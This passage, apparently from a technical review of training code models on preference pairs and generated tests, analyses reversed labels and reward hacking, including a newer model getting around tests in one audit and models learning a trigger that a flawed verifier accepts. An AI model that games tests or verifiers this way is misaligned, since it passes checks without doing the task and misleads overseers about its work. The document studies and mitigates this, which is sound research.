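The gap between the model's scores for the better and worse answers stops growing at 2 points when 12% of the labels are reversed, and at 0.85 points when 30% are. The model still ranks the answers correctly as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, but with less confidence. This assumes that the model treats the pairs as alike. A large model trained on few pairs may instead memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

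The estimate also fails when errors repeat. If the test writer always misreads a certain kind of request, nearly all the labels for those requests may be reversed, even if they make up only 2% of the dataset. The model would then learn to prefer the worse answer to such requests, while its average accuracy still looked good.

The experiments described earlier don't show what share of reversed labels starts to damage a model, because neither increased that share step by step. *ACECODER*'s labels were still useful without the test filter, but training on random pairs lowered the score of CodeDPO's small model by about ten points. Half the labels in random pairs are reversed, so the formula predicts no preference in either direction. The drop in score shows that bad pairs can also damage a model's general ability to write code.

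Training with DPO on fixed pairs also limits how much a model can exploit the tests, because it can't earn a reward for a new program that happens to pass them. Training a reward model on the pairs only delays the problem until another model is trained against its scores.

### When models exploit weak tests

A model exploits weak tests when training makes it better at passing them without making it better at the task. It first has to produce, by chance, an answer that passes the tests without solving the task, because GRPO can only reinforce what the model samples. More capable models may find more of these answers. In Rajan's audit, for example, the newer model got around the tests on far more tasks than the older one.

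The exploit also has to earn more reward than an honest attempt. A trick that always passes gains little over honest answers that pass 90% of the time, but it earns 20 times as much reward as honest answers that pass 5% of the time. The pressure to exploit is therefore strongest on prompts that are too hard for the model, where generated tests are also least reliable. It is stronger still if one trick works on many prompts, as in the arithmetic experiment, because every success reinforces the same habit. Such a habit can start as a harmless shortcut, without any intention to deceive.

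Rising training reward doesn't show whether a model is improving or exploiting labelling errors, because both raise it. Plesner and colleagues replaced the executed tests with a judge model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the predicted reward kept rising while the true reward on held-out problems peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true reward ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 from real tests. Each judge had only one run, but the first result shows why developers should regularly score the model on held-out prompts with tests not used in training.

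A small number of trusted rewards can also limit the damage. In the arithmetic task, Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten was enough to recover most of the accuracy in runs that would otherwise have levelled off, but runs that would have collapsed needed it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the flawed verifier accepted everything and nearly all the useful training signal came from the perfect one.
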